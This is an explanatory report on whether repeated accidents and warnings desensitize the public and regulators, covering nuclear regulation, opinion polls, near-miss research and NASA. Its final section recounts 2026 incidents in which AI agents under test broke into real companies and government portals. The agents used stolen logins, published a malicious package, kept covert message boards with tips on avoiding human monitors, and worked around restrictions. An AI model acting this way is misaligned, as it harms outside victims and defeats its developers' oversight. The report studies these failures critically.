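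The inspection cuts are the most immediate change for existing plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites long-term evidence that plants have performed better since 2000. NRC staff say that an engineering team inspection that took 175 hours every year will now happen every three years. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), puts the cut in security inspection at about 50 percent. Commissioner Marzano, a Biden appointee, approved the safety changes in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), so support for the cuts was not confined to one party.

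Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 17 measures in the 553-page July licensing proposal, including license renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20. The proposal would allow more work on a site before the NRC grants a permit, and plant owners could make more changes without prior approval if a risk calculation showed little effect. All reactors could use the more flexible approach to emergency planning now limited to small and unconventional designs. Regulators could allow reactors in more populated areas if the benefits to society outweighed the risks. The NRC says the package could save it and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

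The radiation proposal would drop ALARA, the principle that plants and hospitals must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit. ALARA is based on the assumption that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. The proposal would keep the legal limits, with stricter precautions as a worker's dose approached them.

### Data centers, supporters and critics

The order names AI among the energy-intensive industries that reactors could power, and ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) links the plan to surging demand from data centers. In September 2024 Constellation, the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, agreed to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. The company had closed the reactor in 2019 because the reactor was losing money.

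Power demand from data centers helps explain why changing nuclear rules became urgent, but it explains less well why the changes loosened them. Congress had already told the NRC, in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The industry had complained about backfits and inspections for decades, and public support had recovered from its low after Fukushima. In Kingdon's terms, rising demand opened a policy window for existing proposals to loosen the rules, just as accidents had for proposals to tighten them, so a policy window does not inherently favor safety.

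Supporters' strongest argument is that some costs bring no detectable benefit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the radiation proposal removes ambiguity and that the limits protecting workers and the public are not changing. The industry's trade association says its members will keep doses low anyway. They have some reason to, because work is slower and more expensive in areas with more radiation.

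Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that parts of the radiation proposal could allow higher doses in certain cases, though still below the limit. Both sides can be right, because the proposal removes the duty to keep doses below the limit and relies on habit and self-interest instead. A company building its first reactor lacks the decades of practice that existing plants have.

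Some supporters of nuclear power also have reservations. In the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the group's president, Judi Greenwald, welcomed many of the changes but said the NRC "must put guardrails in place". She also asked the agency to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote.

The more serious worry is that the NRC will become less independent, and so less willing to enforce even the rules that remain. The order says the agency's mission shall include "facilitating nuclear power", and in June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended. This partly resembles the situation of the Atomic Energy Commission and of Japan's regulator before Fukushima, though the NRC is still a separate agency and does not sell reactors.

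The advisory committee on reactor safeguards, a panel of outside experts, has checked the staff's work since before Three Mile Island. Under the November rule, it will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman endorsed the change. Still, the corrosion at Davis-Besse did not involve a novel design, and nobody had marked it as urgent until workers found the hole.

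### Restarts and reversals abroad

Japan had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024. The government's 2025 energy plan dropped the earlier aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

Japan kept its 2013 standards as it restarted reactors. In November 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But parliament weakened one reform. After Fukushima it had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20 years. A 2023 law lets owners exclude from this limit the time a reactor spent shut down for reasons such as regulatory reviews, so some reactors could still be running more than 60 years after they first started. One of the regulator's five commissioners voted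 against the change.

Several European countries have also reconsidered phasing out nuclear power. Sweden's parliament agreed in 2010 to let new reactors replace old ones, thirty years after a referendum that favored a phase-out. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Italy closed its reactors after a vote that followed Chernobyl, and rejected a return to nuclear power in another vote three months after Fukushima. In 2025, however, its government approved a bill to allow new plants. Germany, by contrast, completed its phase-out.

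These reversals are weak evidence against a regulatory ratchet, because a country can abandon a nuclear phase-out while keeping every safety requirement. The reversals do show that the strongest political reactions to accidents were among the easiest to undo, at least where the reactors were still standing.

### Which measures lasted

| Measure | Accident behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator training and INPO inspections | Three Mile Island | Lasted |
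| Portable backup equipment at US plants | Fukushima | Lasted, permanent rule in 2019 |
| Japan's standards for existing reactors | Fukushima | Lasted |
| Protection of backup equipment against recalculated hazards | Fukushima | Weakened, dropped from the 2019 rule |
| Japan's limit on reactor lifetimes | Fukushima | Weakened in 2023 |
| NRC grading of plant management | Three Mile Island | Replaced in 2000 |

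Equipment and training held up best. Once a utility has bought the pumps and built the simulator, removing them saves little, and both may help it run the plant. Requirements with continuing costs, or with large costs still to come, were more vulnerable. Inspection hours are a continuing cost, and they were cut in 2026. But the NRC had already rebuilt the inspection program in 2000, so the cuts did not repeal any single accident's reform.

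Some rule changes remove a requirement, while others keep it but make it less expensive to meet. The October 2026 rule on test data seems to be the second kind. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The 2019 vote removed a requirement, because a plant could satisfy the final rule without protecting its equipment against the worst flood its own engineers now thought possible. Dropping ALARA would also remove a requirement, though perhaps a small one.

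The inspection cuts are harder to classify. The standards are unchanged, but the NRC will have fewer chances to notice when a plant falls short of them. A good safety record might mean that many inspections were unnecessary, or that they were working. To tell the difference, the NRC would need to count the serious faults that its yearly engineering inspections caught and estimate how many could safely have gone undetected for up to two more years.

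## Surveys and experiments on repeated warnings

Rules can outlast public concern, so their survival is poor evidence of whether people have become desensitized. Better evidence comes from polls on nuclear power taken before and after all three accidents, and from studies of how people respond to near misses, false alarms and repeated bad news.

### Half a century of American polls

American opinion began turning against nuclear power in the mid-1970s, and the Three Mile Island accident reinforced that shift, according to the standard history of the subject, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). This account of the two sociologists' finding comes from a summary by Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues in *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe* (2018).

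Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the ten months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared in the fall around the time the Kemeny Commission reported, and was back to 12 by January 1980. Nothing new had gone wrong at a reactor before the second drop, so an official report and the news coverage of it seem to have been enough to cause it.

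Views about safety moved much less. Between Harris polls in October 1978 and the week after the accident, the share of people calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30 percent. The wording of a question often affected answers more than the accident did. Across twelve questions, opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance about safety the question offered.

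People were always more reluctant to have a plant nearby than to support nuclear power in general. Gallup found 45 percent of Americans against a plant in their area in 1976, 60 percent just after Three Mile Island and 73 percent just after Chernobyl. But Harris had already found 56 percent opposed in October 1978, before Three Mile Island. If the two pollsters' questions are comparable, most of the increase between Gallup's first two polls came before the accident.

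The American response to Chernobyl is less clear, partly because Rosa seems to have described it in two ways. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) wrote that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl "crystallized opposition by a vast majority". In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he is reported as saying that Chernobyl had little effect and that much of the shift coincided with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s. The other figures fit the second account better. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* reports that American opposition rose 5 points after the explosion, to 49 percent, which is too small a rise to have turned an ambivalent public hostile.

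Since 1994 Gallup has asked whether people favor nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. The figures below come from Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, and from its article on the 1986 poll.

| Gallup poll | In favor |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% |
| 2001 | 46% |
| 2010 | 62% |
| Early March 2011, just before Fukushima | 57% |
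| March 2012 | 57% |
| 2016 | 44% |
| 2025 | 61% |

This series showed no effect from Fukushima a year later, although seven in ten Americans had told Gallup within days of the tsunami that they were more worried about a nuclear disaster at home. The largest fall in support came afterward, without a new accident. Gallup attributes it to cheap oil and gas, which is plausible, but the polls did not test that explanation. Bisconti Research, which works for the nuclear industry, did find a drop after Fukushima. Its *Americans’ Support for Nuclear Energy Solidifies, New National Survey Shows* (2012) puts support at 71 percent in February 2011 and 62 percent six months after the accident. The two results are compatible if support dipped and then recovered within the year.

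In Gallup's latest poll, from March 2026, 46 percent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since Gallup began asking that question in 2013. But 53 percent still opposed a nuclear plant in their area, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Opposition was 63 percent in 2001 and 2005.

An older Gallup question is more relevant to regulation than any of these. In 1976, 40 percent of Americans wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place. The figure rose to 66 percent after Three Mile Island, fell to 55 percent by 1980, about a year later, and returned to 66 percent after Chernobyl. This second rise is mild evidence against desensitization, though Chernobyl might have been expected to push the figure higher than Three Mile Island did, because it killed people and Three Mile Island didn't.

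### Europe before and after Chernobyl

European opinion moved much further in 1986. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Chernobyl's Other Legacy*, compared national polls from just before the explosion, just after it and a year later. Opposition rose by about 30 points in Finland, Yugoslavia and Greece, by 12 in France and by 6 in the United States. After a year it had eased in some places but not returned to its earlier level in any country studied. In Yugoslavia, opposition rose from 42 to 78 percent and was still 24 points above its starting level a year later.

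They also found that opinion generally shifted further in countries where radiation doses were higher, which suggests that the public was reacting to a real hazard. Opinion in Greece shifted far more than its dose would suggest, and Renn points out that an unusually large share of Greeks had been undecided beforehand.

Renn thinks that people who have taken a side are partly "inoculated" against bad news. After Three Mile Island, opposition in West Germany, France and Britain rose only briefly, and within a year support was at or above its earlier level. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no settled view, opinion turned skeptical and stayed that way. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, although 76 percent of the French regarded the accident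 as serious or catastrophic. People could evidently take an accident seriously without changing their minds about their own country's reactors.

Researchers disagree about how long Chernobyl affected public attitudes toward nuclear energy. *The Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy* (1988), by Connie de Boer and Ineke Catsburg, reviewed polls taken around the accidents. Poortinga (2014) cites it for a rebound effect, a quick return to normal. But the review appeared only two years after the explosion, and one Dutch study shows why an early rebound can be misleading.

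Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, questioned the same Dutch people four times. The first interviews happened to take place two months before the Chernobyl explosion. One month after it, attitudes were more hostile to nuclear power, and five months later they had partly recovered. But at the end of 1987, nineteen months after the accident, attitudes were more hostile than at any earlier point. People's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant rose steadily throughout.

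This study has the best design of the Chernobyl studies because it measured change in the same individuals. It had no comparison group that hadn't heard of Chernobyl, so it can't separate the accident's effect on the later hardening of attitudes from that of two years of Dutch argument about reactors. Being interviewed four times on the same subject may also have affected people's answers. A separate series supports the finding that the change lasted. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) report that about 60 percent of the Dutch had a negative attitude toward large-scale nuclear energy from 1986 to 1993, with only a slight recovery after the accident.

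Attitudes also changed more than behavior. More than 70 percent of West Germans wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy, yet only 15 percent were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health. Renn reports that the people who most needed to change their diets did so no more often than others. Changing an opinion about national policy takes no effort, which may be one reason such opinions change so readily after an accident.

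### Fukushima around the world

GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) describes a poll of 23,231 people in 23 countries in the summer after the tsunami. Eight of the countries with reactors had taken part in a similar survey in 2005. Between the two surveys, opposition to building new plants rose from 73 to 90 percent in Germany, 51 to 82 in Mexico, 66 to 83 in France, 61 to 80 in Russia and 76 to 84 in Japan. Support for new plants was flat in the United States, at 39 percent, and rose slightly in Britain, from 33 to 37.

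The two surveys were taken in 2005 and 2011, so the changes also include the effects of everything else that happened in between. Still, PoliticsHome's *Where was the 'Fukushima effect'?* supports the British result, reporting that academics who had tracked British opinion since 2005 were surprised to find that opposition had fallen. *Reconciling nuclear risk* offers an explanation from a different British sample, in which supporters kept their view by stressing that the country needed nuclear power.

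Two research teams used the same worldwide poll to study why support for nuclear power fell more in some countries than in others after the Fukushima accident, and they disagreed about the effect of distance from Japan. In March and April 2011, pollsters had asked people for their current view of nuclear power and the view they had held before the earthquake. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) concluded that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) reanalyzed the data with a model better suited to people grouped within countries, and found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan and in countries where new reactors were under construction.

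The reanalysis uses the better method, but both studies rely on people's memory of what they used to think. Verplanken, who knew what the Dutch participants had said before Chernobyl, found that the change they reported was only weakly related to the change that had occurred. Bauer and colleagues found that people asked after Fukushima overstated how much their views had changed.

Bauer and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting polls taken before and after each accident. They calculated acceptance as the share in favor among those who gave an opinion, so an evenly split country scores 50 percent. The second column below gives their median results, and the other two draw on the polls described above.

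| Accident | Median fall in acceptance | How long it lasted | Where opinion barely moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 11 points, 11 countries | Under a year in West Germany, France and Britain; partly recovered in the US after nine months | Japan, West Germany |
| Chernobyl | 33 points, 17 countries | More than a year across Western Europe, at least seven years in the Netherlands | United States, relative to Europe |
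| Fukushima | 17 points, 32 countries | No net change in the US after a year | Britain, United States |

Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same INES rating, but Fukushima had about half the effect on opinion. Desensitization could explain the difference, as could distance, since most of the countries in the sample are European and received almost no fallout from Japan. The sample also changed between the accidents, although support still fell less after Fukushima in Italy and in a group made up of Denmark, France, Germany and the United States, all of which have figures for both accidents.

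Among the eleven countries with data on both accidents, those that reacted most strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react most strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to cultural memory, a society's stock of shared images and stories about nuclear power. This explanation fits the correlation, but a correlation across eleven countries can't establish it, and something more permanent, such as a strong Green party, could explain both reactions. Their results for Three Mile Island don't fit the explanation well, because reactions to that accident were almost unrelated to reactions to Chernobyl.

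This kind of memory may also be specific to nuclear accidents. *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima* (Perko, Turcanu and Gennen, 2012) cites research finding that the public accepted other disasters more readily than Chernobyl and that the media forgot them sooner. Even opinion on nuclear power can reverse over time. *On 40th Anniversary of Chernobyl Disaster* (Goble, 2026) reports a Russian poll in which 78 percent favored nuclear plants, compared with 14 percent in 1990.

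Three accidents in 32 years are a poor test of habituation. A person who was 20 at the time of Three Mile Island was 52 at the time of Fukushima, and had seen one comparable accident in between, Chernobyl. The polls measure how people respond to rare shocks, and people may respond quite differently to monthly ones.

Public opinion is also only loosely tied to policy. In the GlobeScan poll, 83 percent of the French opposed new reactors, and a decade later their president announced six. All of Japan's reactors went offline while 57 percent of the public wanted to keep using the existing plants.

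### Did *The China Syndrome* prepare the public?

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor cover-up, had been showing for twelve days when the Three Mile Island accident began. Journalists compared the accident to the film once officials started contradicting one another. Some writers have concluded that the film strengthened the public's reaction, and a few infer that realistic fiction could prepare people for accidents with other technologies.

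The polls give this claim little support. Harris found a majority against local plants five months before the film opened, and CBS News and The New York Times got nearly the same answers to a similar question shortly after the accident. On the question about safety, the film and the accident together raised the share of worried answers by 2 points, so the film can't have changed these particular opinions much.

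The film could have affected things the polls measured badly or not at all, such as how frightened people were that week, how readily they believed the company was lying, and how much airtime the networks gave the story. Separating the film's effect from the accident's would require polls from the twelve days between them. Even comparing people who had seen the film with people who hadn't would be unreliable, since those already worried about reactors were probably more likely to see it. The film may still have had an effect in 1979, but Chernobyl and Fukushima moved opinion further in many countries without a film beforehand, so fiction was clearly not necessary for an accident to change opinion.

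### What people learn from a lucky escape

Near misses make poor focusing events, as the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse showed, and experiments suggest that they may also do harm. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University reported the basic result in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of them NASA staff, had to decide whether an imaginary Mars rover should drive on or wait. They were told that a severe storm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels.

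Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen, reports that about three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups could repeat the 40 percent figure correctly. The people who knew about the earlier escapes understood the risk but were more comfortable with it.

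In another experiment, participants judged a project manager who had skipped a review and launched a spacecraft with a possible design flaw. Some read that the mission went perfectly, some that the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, and some that the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the spacecraft survived by luck as when the mission went perfectly, and far lower when it was lost, though the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

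The rover drivers were not necessarily wrong. Surviving a danger is evidence that it is smaller than you thought, unless you are certain of the odds. Suppose a driver thinks the risk on each trip is equally likely to be 40 percent, as the forecasters say, or 10 percent. The driver's overall estimate is then 25 percent. The chance of three safe trips is 22 percent if the risk is 40 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), but 73 percent if it is 10 percent. After three safe trips, the driver should think the lower figure about three times as likely as the higher one, which reduces the overall estimate to 17 percent.

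Escaping harm a few times can justify some extra confidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring a figure you accept as correct, which is what Dillon and Tinsley think their participants did. Real officials rarely have a figure as firm as 40 percent, however, and it can be very hard for outsiders to tell whether those officials are learning or fooling themselves.

The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguished between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not happen and seeing it as one that almost did. They gave people decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk when the description showed only that earlier events had ended well, but became more willing to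 take precautions when it made clear how close those events had come to disaster.

Three Mile Island could be read as evidence of safety or of danger, because the containment held but half the core melted. Resources observes that optimists pointed to the emergency systems that had worked, while pessimists thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. People who wanted new rules therefore had reason to stress how close the disaster had been. The company and its suppliers had reason to play it down, and they had most of the technical information.

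A choice about an imaginary rover takes a few minutes and puts no one's job at risk, whereas an official deciding whether to shut a plant has colleagues, lawyers, procedures and a budget, any of which might correct the bias or make it worse. For some evidence from real organizations, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analyzed the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of danger. This closely matches the laboratory finding, although airlines may learn more than companies in less supervised industries because they report their incidents to a regulator that investigates them.

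### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the same process inside an organization in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers expected hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had burned part of a ring.

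When the engineers found the damage, they ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that the second ring was a backup. They classified the erosion as an acceptable risk, and the next flights returned safely. When worse damage appeared, they analyzed it the same way and widened the range they considered acceptable. By 1985 they were finding damage on most flights. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a departure from what they expected as normal because it keeps doing no harm.

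On January 27, 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching the next morning, because cold stiffened the rings and the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their data, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members.

Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed safety rules. She considered this more disturbing than what many people had assumed, which was that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Normalization in this sense differs from boredom, because the engineers paid close attention to the O-rings for years and took each safe flight as further evidence that the next would be safe.

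Replacing the shuttle's O-rings after the Challenger accident did not remove the fault, which lay in NASA's culture and procedures. Insulating foam had been striking shuttles since the first flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece dented part of a booster, and the agency kept flying. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. The investigation board drew on Vaughan's work and found the same pattern as in Challenger. NASA had reorganized its safety program after that accident, which suggests that the lessons of an accident may not last.

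Vaughan persuasively explains how acceptance grew, but she chose a case that ended in disaster. Engineers accept small anomalies in every complex machine, most of which never hurt anyone. Without a count of the harmless ones, nobody can calculate how often normalization leads to an accident or tell an organization which of its accepted faults will cause one.

### False alarms, strange weather and stolen data

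A false alarm differs from a near miss in that the danger never arrives. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect of false alarms in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told people to expect an electric shock, then canceled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear than the first time.

Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found less effect when they asked South Carolina residents about two hurricanes in 1996. The first had been a false alarm for these residents, yet few gave that as a reason for staying home during the second. A 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys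 Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents would take shelter.

The tornado casualty figures deserve more weight than the surveys because they record what happened in real storms, not what people say they did or would do. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how well their houses withstand wind, and Simmons and Sutter could adjust only for the differences they had data on. The evidence supports a cry-wolf effect in some settings, but not a general rule that people stop listening to repeated warnings.

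Researchers have also used weather to study how quickly people get used to real changes in conditions. For *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019), Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to measure how much people in each county talked about the weather when it was unusually hot or cold for the time of year. People posted a lot about unusual temperatures at first, but less when they recurred. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years.

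The researchers then checked whether people had adapted or had merely stopped remarking on the temperatures. Extreme temperatures that no longer drew comment still made the general mood of people's posts more negative. If this holds for other problems, a fall in public discussion does not mean the harm has stopped bothering people. Twitter users were not typical Americans, though, and someone who stops posting about the heat may still vote for a climate policy.

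A memory of two to eight years is far too short to explain why the countries most affected by Chernobyl reacted most strongly to Fukushima, twenty-five years later. People probably remember a single dramatic accident differently from a series of warm winters. Which kind of memory applies to a new hazard will depend on how often it produces events and whether any one of them stands out.

Of these cases, data breaches are the most like a steady stream of moderately bad news about a technology. Lillian Ablon and colleagues at the research organization RAND surveyed Americans in 2015 for *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016). About a quarter remembered being told in the previous year that their data had been exposed. Only 11 percent of those affected stopped dealing with the company, and 77 percent were highly satisfied with its response.

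When customers stay with a company after a breach notice, people often call it breach fatigue. A single survey can't show fatigue, because nobody knows how the same people reacted to their first notice. Most of them may have lost little and judged correctly that leaving wasn't worth the trouble. *The Impact of Information Security Breaches* (Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Lei Zhou, 2011) looked at investors over time and found that news of a breach hurt a company's share price less after September 2001 than before. Investors may have grown used to breaches, or companies may have become better at recovering from them.

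In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about a breach, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Legislators kept copying and extending one another's rules despite consumers' muted reactions. The laws may even have contributed to the fatigue, since they are the reason so many people receive the notices.

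## AI incidents and official responses since 2025

In July 2026, AI companies began to announce a new kind of breach, in which a company's own software broke into a target that no person had chosen.

Most of these cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by running programs and using websites. Developers test an agent's hacking ability with break-in exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated group of computers. They usually switch off the safeguards in customers' versions to see what the model can do without them, which leaves the sandbox as the main precaution.

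People also use AI to attack others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the latest in a series of company reports on such cases that began in March 2025. These attacks resemble sabotage more than reactor accidents, so the sequence below excludes them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models, which it had been testing on hacking exercises.

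OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), begins in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone discovered that they could leave files for one another on an internal server. Later that month, some of them used the same server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both problems at the time, but the managers who handled the security response in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the server, and staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Staff then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

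Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 percent of the exercises that came up on the message board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, breaking into Hugging Face with login details they had found online, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. Days of hacking gained many of them nothing, because they already had the correct answer and had misjudged how OpenAI scored the test.

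Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity. The company disclosed it only five days after the agents first ran code on its servers, but by then the earliest signs inside OpenAI were almost two months old. OpenAI later calculated that a monitoring system it already used elsewhere, but had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

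OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

### What other companies found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23 and within a day found three intrusions, the earliest from April. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30.

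Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that had built the exercises. In one case the model took login details from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. In the third it broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

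On September 9 Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January, that the quick earlier search had missed. The company's staff found the intrusion while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

It also revised its explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After more experiments it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless. The July account had relied on the model's own statements, much as INSAG-1 relied on Soviet statements, but it was corrected within six weeks, compared with six years for INSAG-1.

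Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A mistake at a shared supplier can therefore affect several competitors, just as a weakness in a common reactor design can affect several plants.

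Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup.

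On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data, sometimes on US government sites. The company judged the impact minimal and briefed the White House.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did little damage but provoked the strongest government response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

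The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The information it took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI's models entered at least four Australian government websites in all.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. They told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the event and about a month after they knew of it. (The public summary of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI published between those two dates, does not mention Australia.)

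The government then lost more time. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours, which can help prevent this kind of delay.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Who found or confirmed it | Harm |
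|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fourth case | January 2026 | September 9 | Anthropic | Access to outside systems |
| Claude, first three cases | From April | July 27–30 | Anthropic | Stolen logins, access to live data |
| Gemini | May | September | Google | Access to three companies' systems |
| OpenAI agents on German wiki | Spring | June | Moderators, then independent researchers | More than 15,000 unwanted edits |
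| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | June | September 10 | OpenAI | Non-public data, nothing personal |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | July | July 16 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Code run on dozens of servers, some private data |
| Meta model | By early August | August 5 | Meta | Access to one company's systems |
| Claude on real websites | By early October | October 9 | Anthropic | Minimal, according to Anthropic |

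### More incidents, or more looking?

The most serious incident, the Hugging Face intrusion, was disclosed first, so someone following the news would not have seen the incidents get worse. The several incidents disclosed later were smaller, and most of them had happened earlier; the October cases were the mildest.

The record from January to July looks more like an escalation when incidents are listed in the order they occurred, but there are few of them and the search for them was uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed their past records only after the Hugging Face incident. Until then, any break-in missed at the time would have remained undetected. Companies were also running far more tests. Anthropic's first hacking evaluation, in February 2025, had 40 exercises, and by July 2026 the company had more than 140,000 runs to check. Six of those runs, about 1 in 23,500, led to the three intrusions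 it first reported. At that rate, more testing alone would produce more incidents.

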